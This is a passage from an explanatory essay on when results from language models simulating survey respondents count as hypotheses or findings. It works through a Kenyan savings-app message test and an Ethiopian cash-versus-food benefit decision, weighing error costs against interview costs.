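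Errors often harm someone other than the person who chose to skip the check. A company that launches an unpopular toothpaste loses its own money, so it has good reason to find out what people want. An official or foreign donor who designs a bad benefit loses little, but the people who depend on it may go hungry. An error rate that is acceptable for planning a toothpaste launch can therefore be unacceptable for designing a benefit.

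A model's result is a hypothesis only if someone will ask real people before acting on it, whatever it is called. For example, "Kenyans may prefer the shorter message" is a hypothesis if the company plans to test the message on Kenyans. If the company deletes the longer message and launches the app without that test, it has treated the sentence as a finding.

### An app for Kenya and a benefit for Ethiopia

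Suppose a company drafting a savings app for Kenya has 12 versions of a message about a missed payment. It asks a model to react to them as various Kenyan customers. The simulated customers call two versions confusing and one insulting, so the company rewrites those three. It then shows 30 Kenyans the four versions the simulated customers liked best, plus one picked at random from the others.

The company didn't need to check the simulation first, because 30 people will test the wording before launch and a poor draft wastes only some of the writers' time. If a message confuses one customer in ten, a random group of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those customers. If it confuses one in 50, the chance is only 45 percent. The company should choose the 30 people with care, and include Swahili speakers and people who rarely use apps if it hopes to serve them. If it skipped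 this test, it would be using the simulation to decide what customers see, and would need to know how well the simulation predicts their reactions.

Suppose Ethiopia's government is deciding whether to give poor households cash or food, and a consultant offers a simulated survey. In the study of life satisfaction, two of the four models did worst on Ethiopia, and all four underestimated the effect of income in poorer countries, so they would probably understate how much cash helps. Newer models may do better, but the government can't know whether they do without asking Ethiopians.

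A mistake would hurt poor households, and the government would be treating the simulated result as a finding. A single national check might not be enough, because herders in the dry east and farmers in the highlands may have different needs. At the South African price, interviewing 578 people would cost about 416,000 kronor. If the programme paid a million households 1,000 kronor a year each, that would be 0.04 percent of its annual cost, and separate surveys of ten regions would be 0.4 percent. Saving money is therefore almost no reason to skip the interviews here, though the consultant could still use simulated respondents to find confusing questions before the real survey.

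The decision is harder if fighting makes interviews impossible in some regions. Waiting for a survey could leave people without help, so the government might reasonably consider a simulation alongside surveys from neighbouring countries and reports from local aid workers. It could begin with payments that are easy to change and ask the first recipients whether cash or food would help them more.
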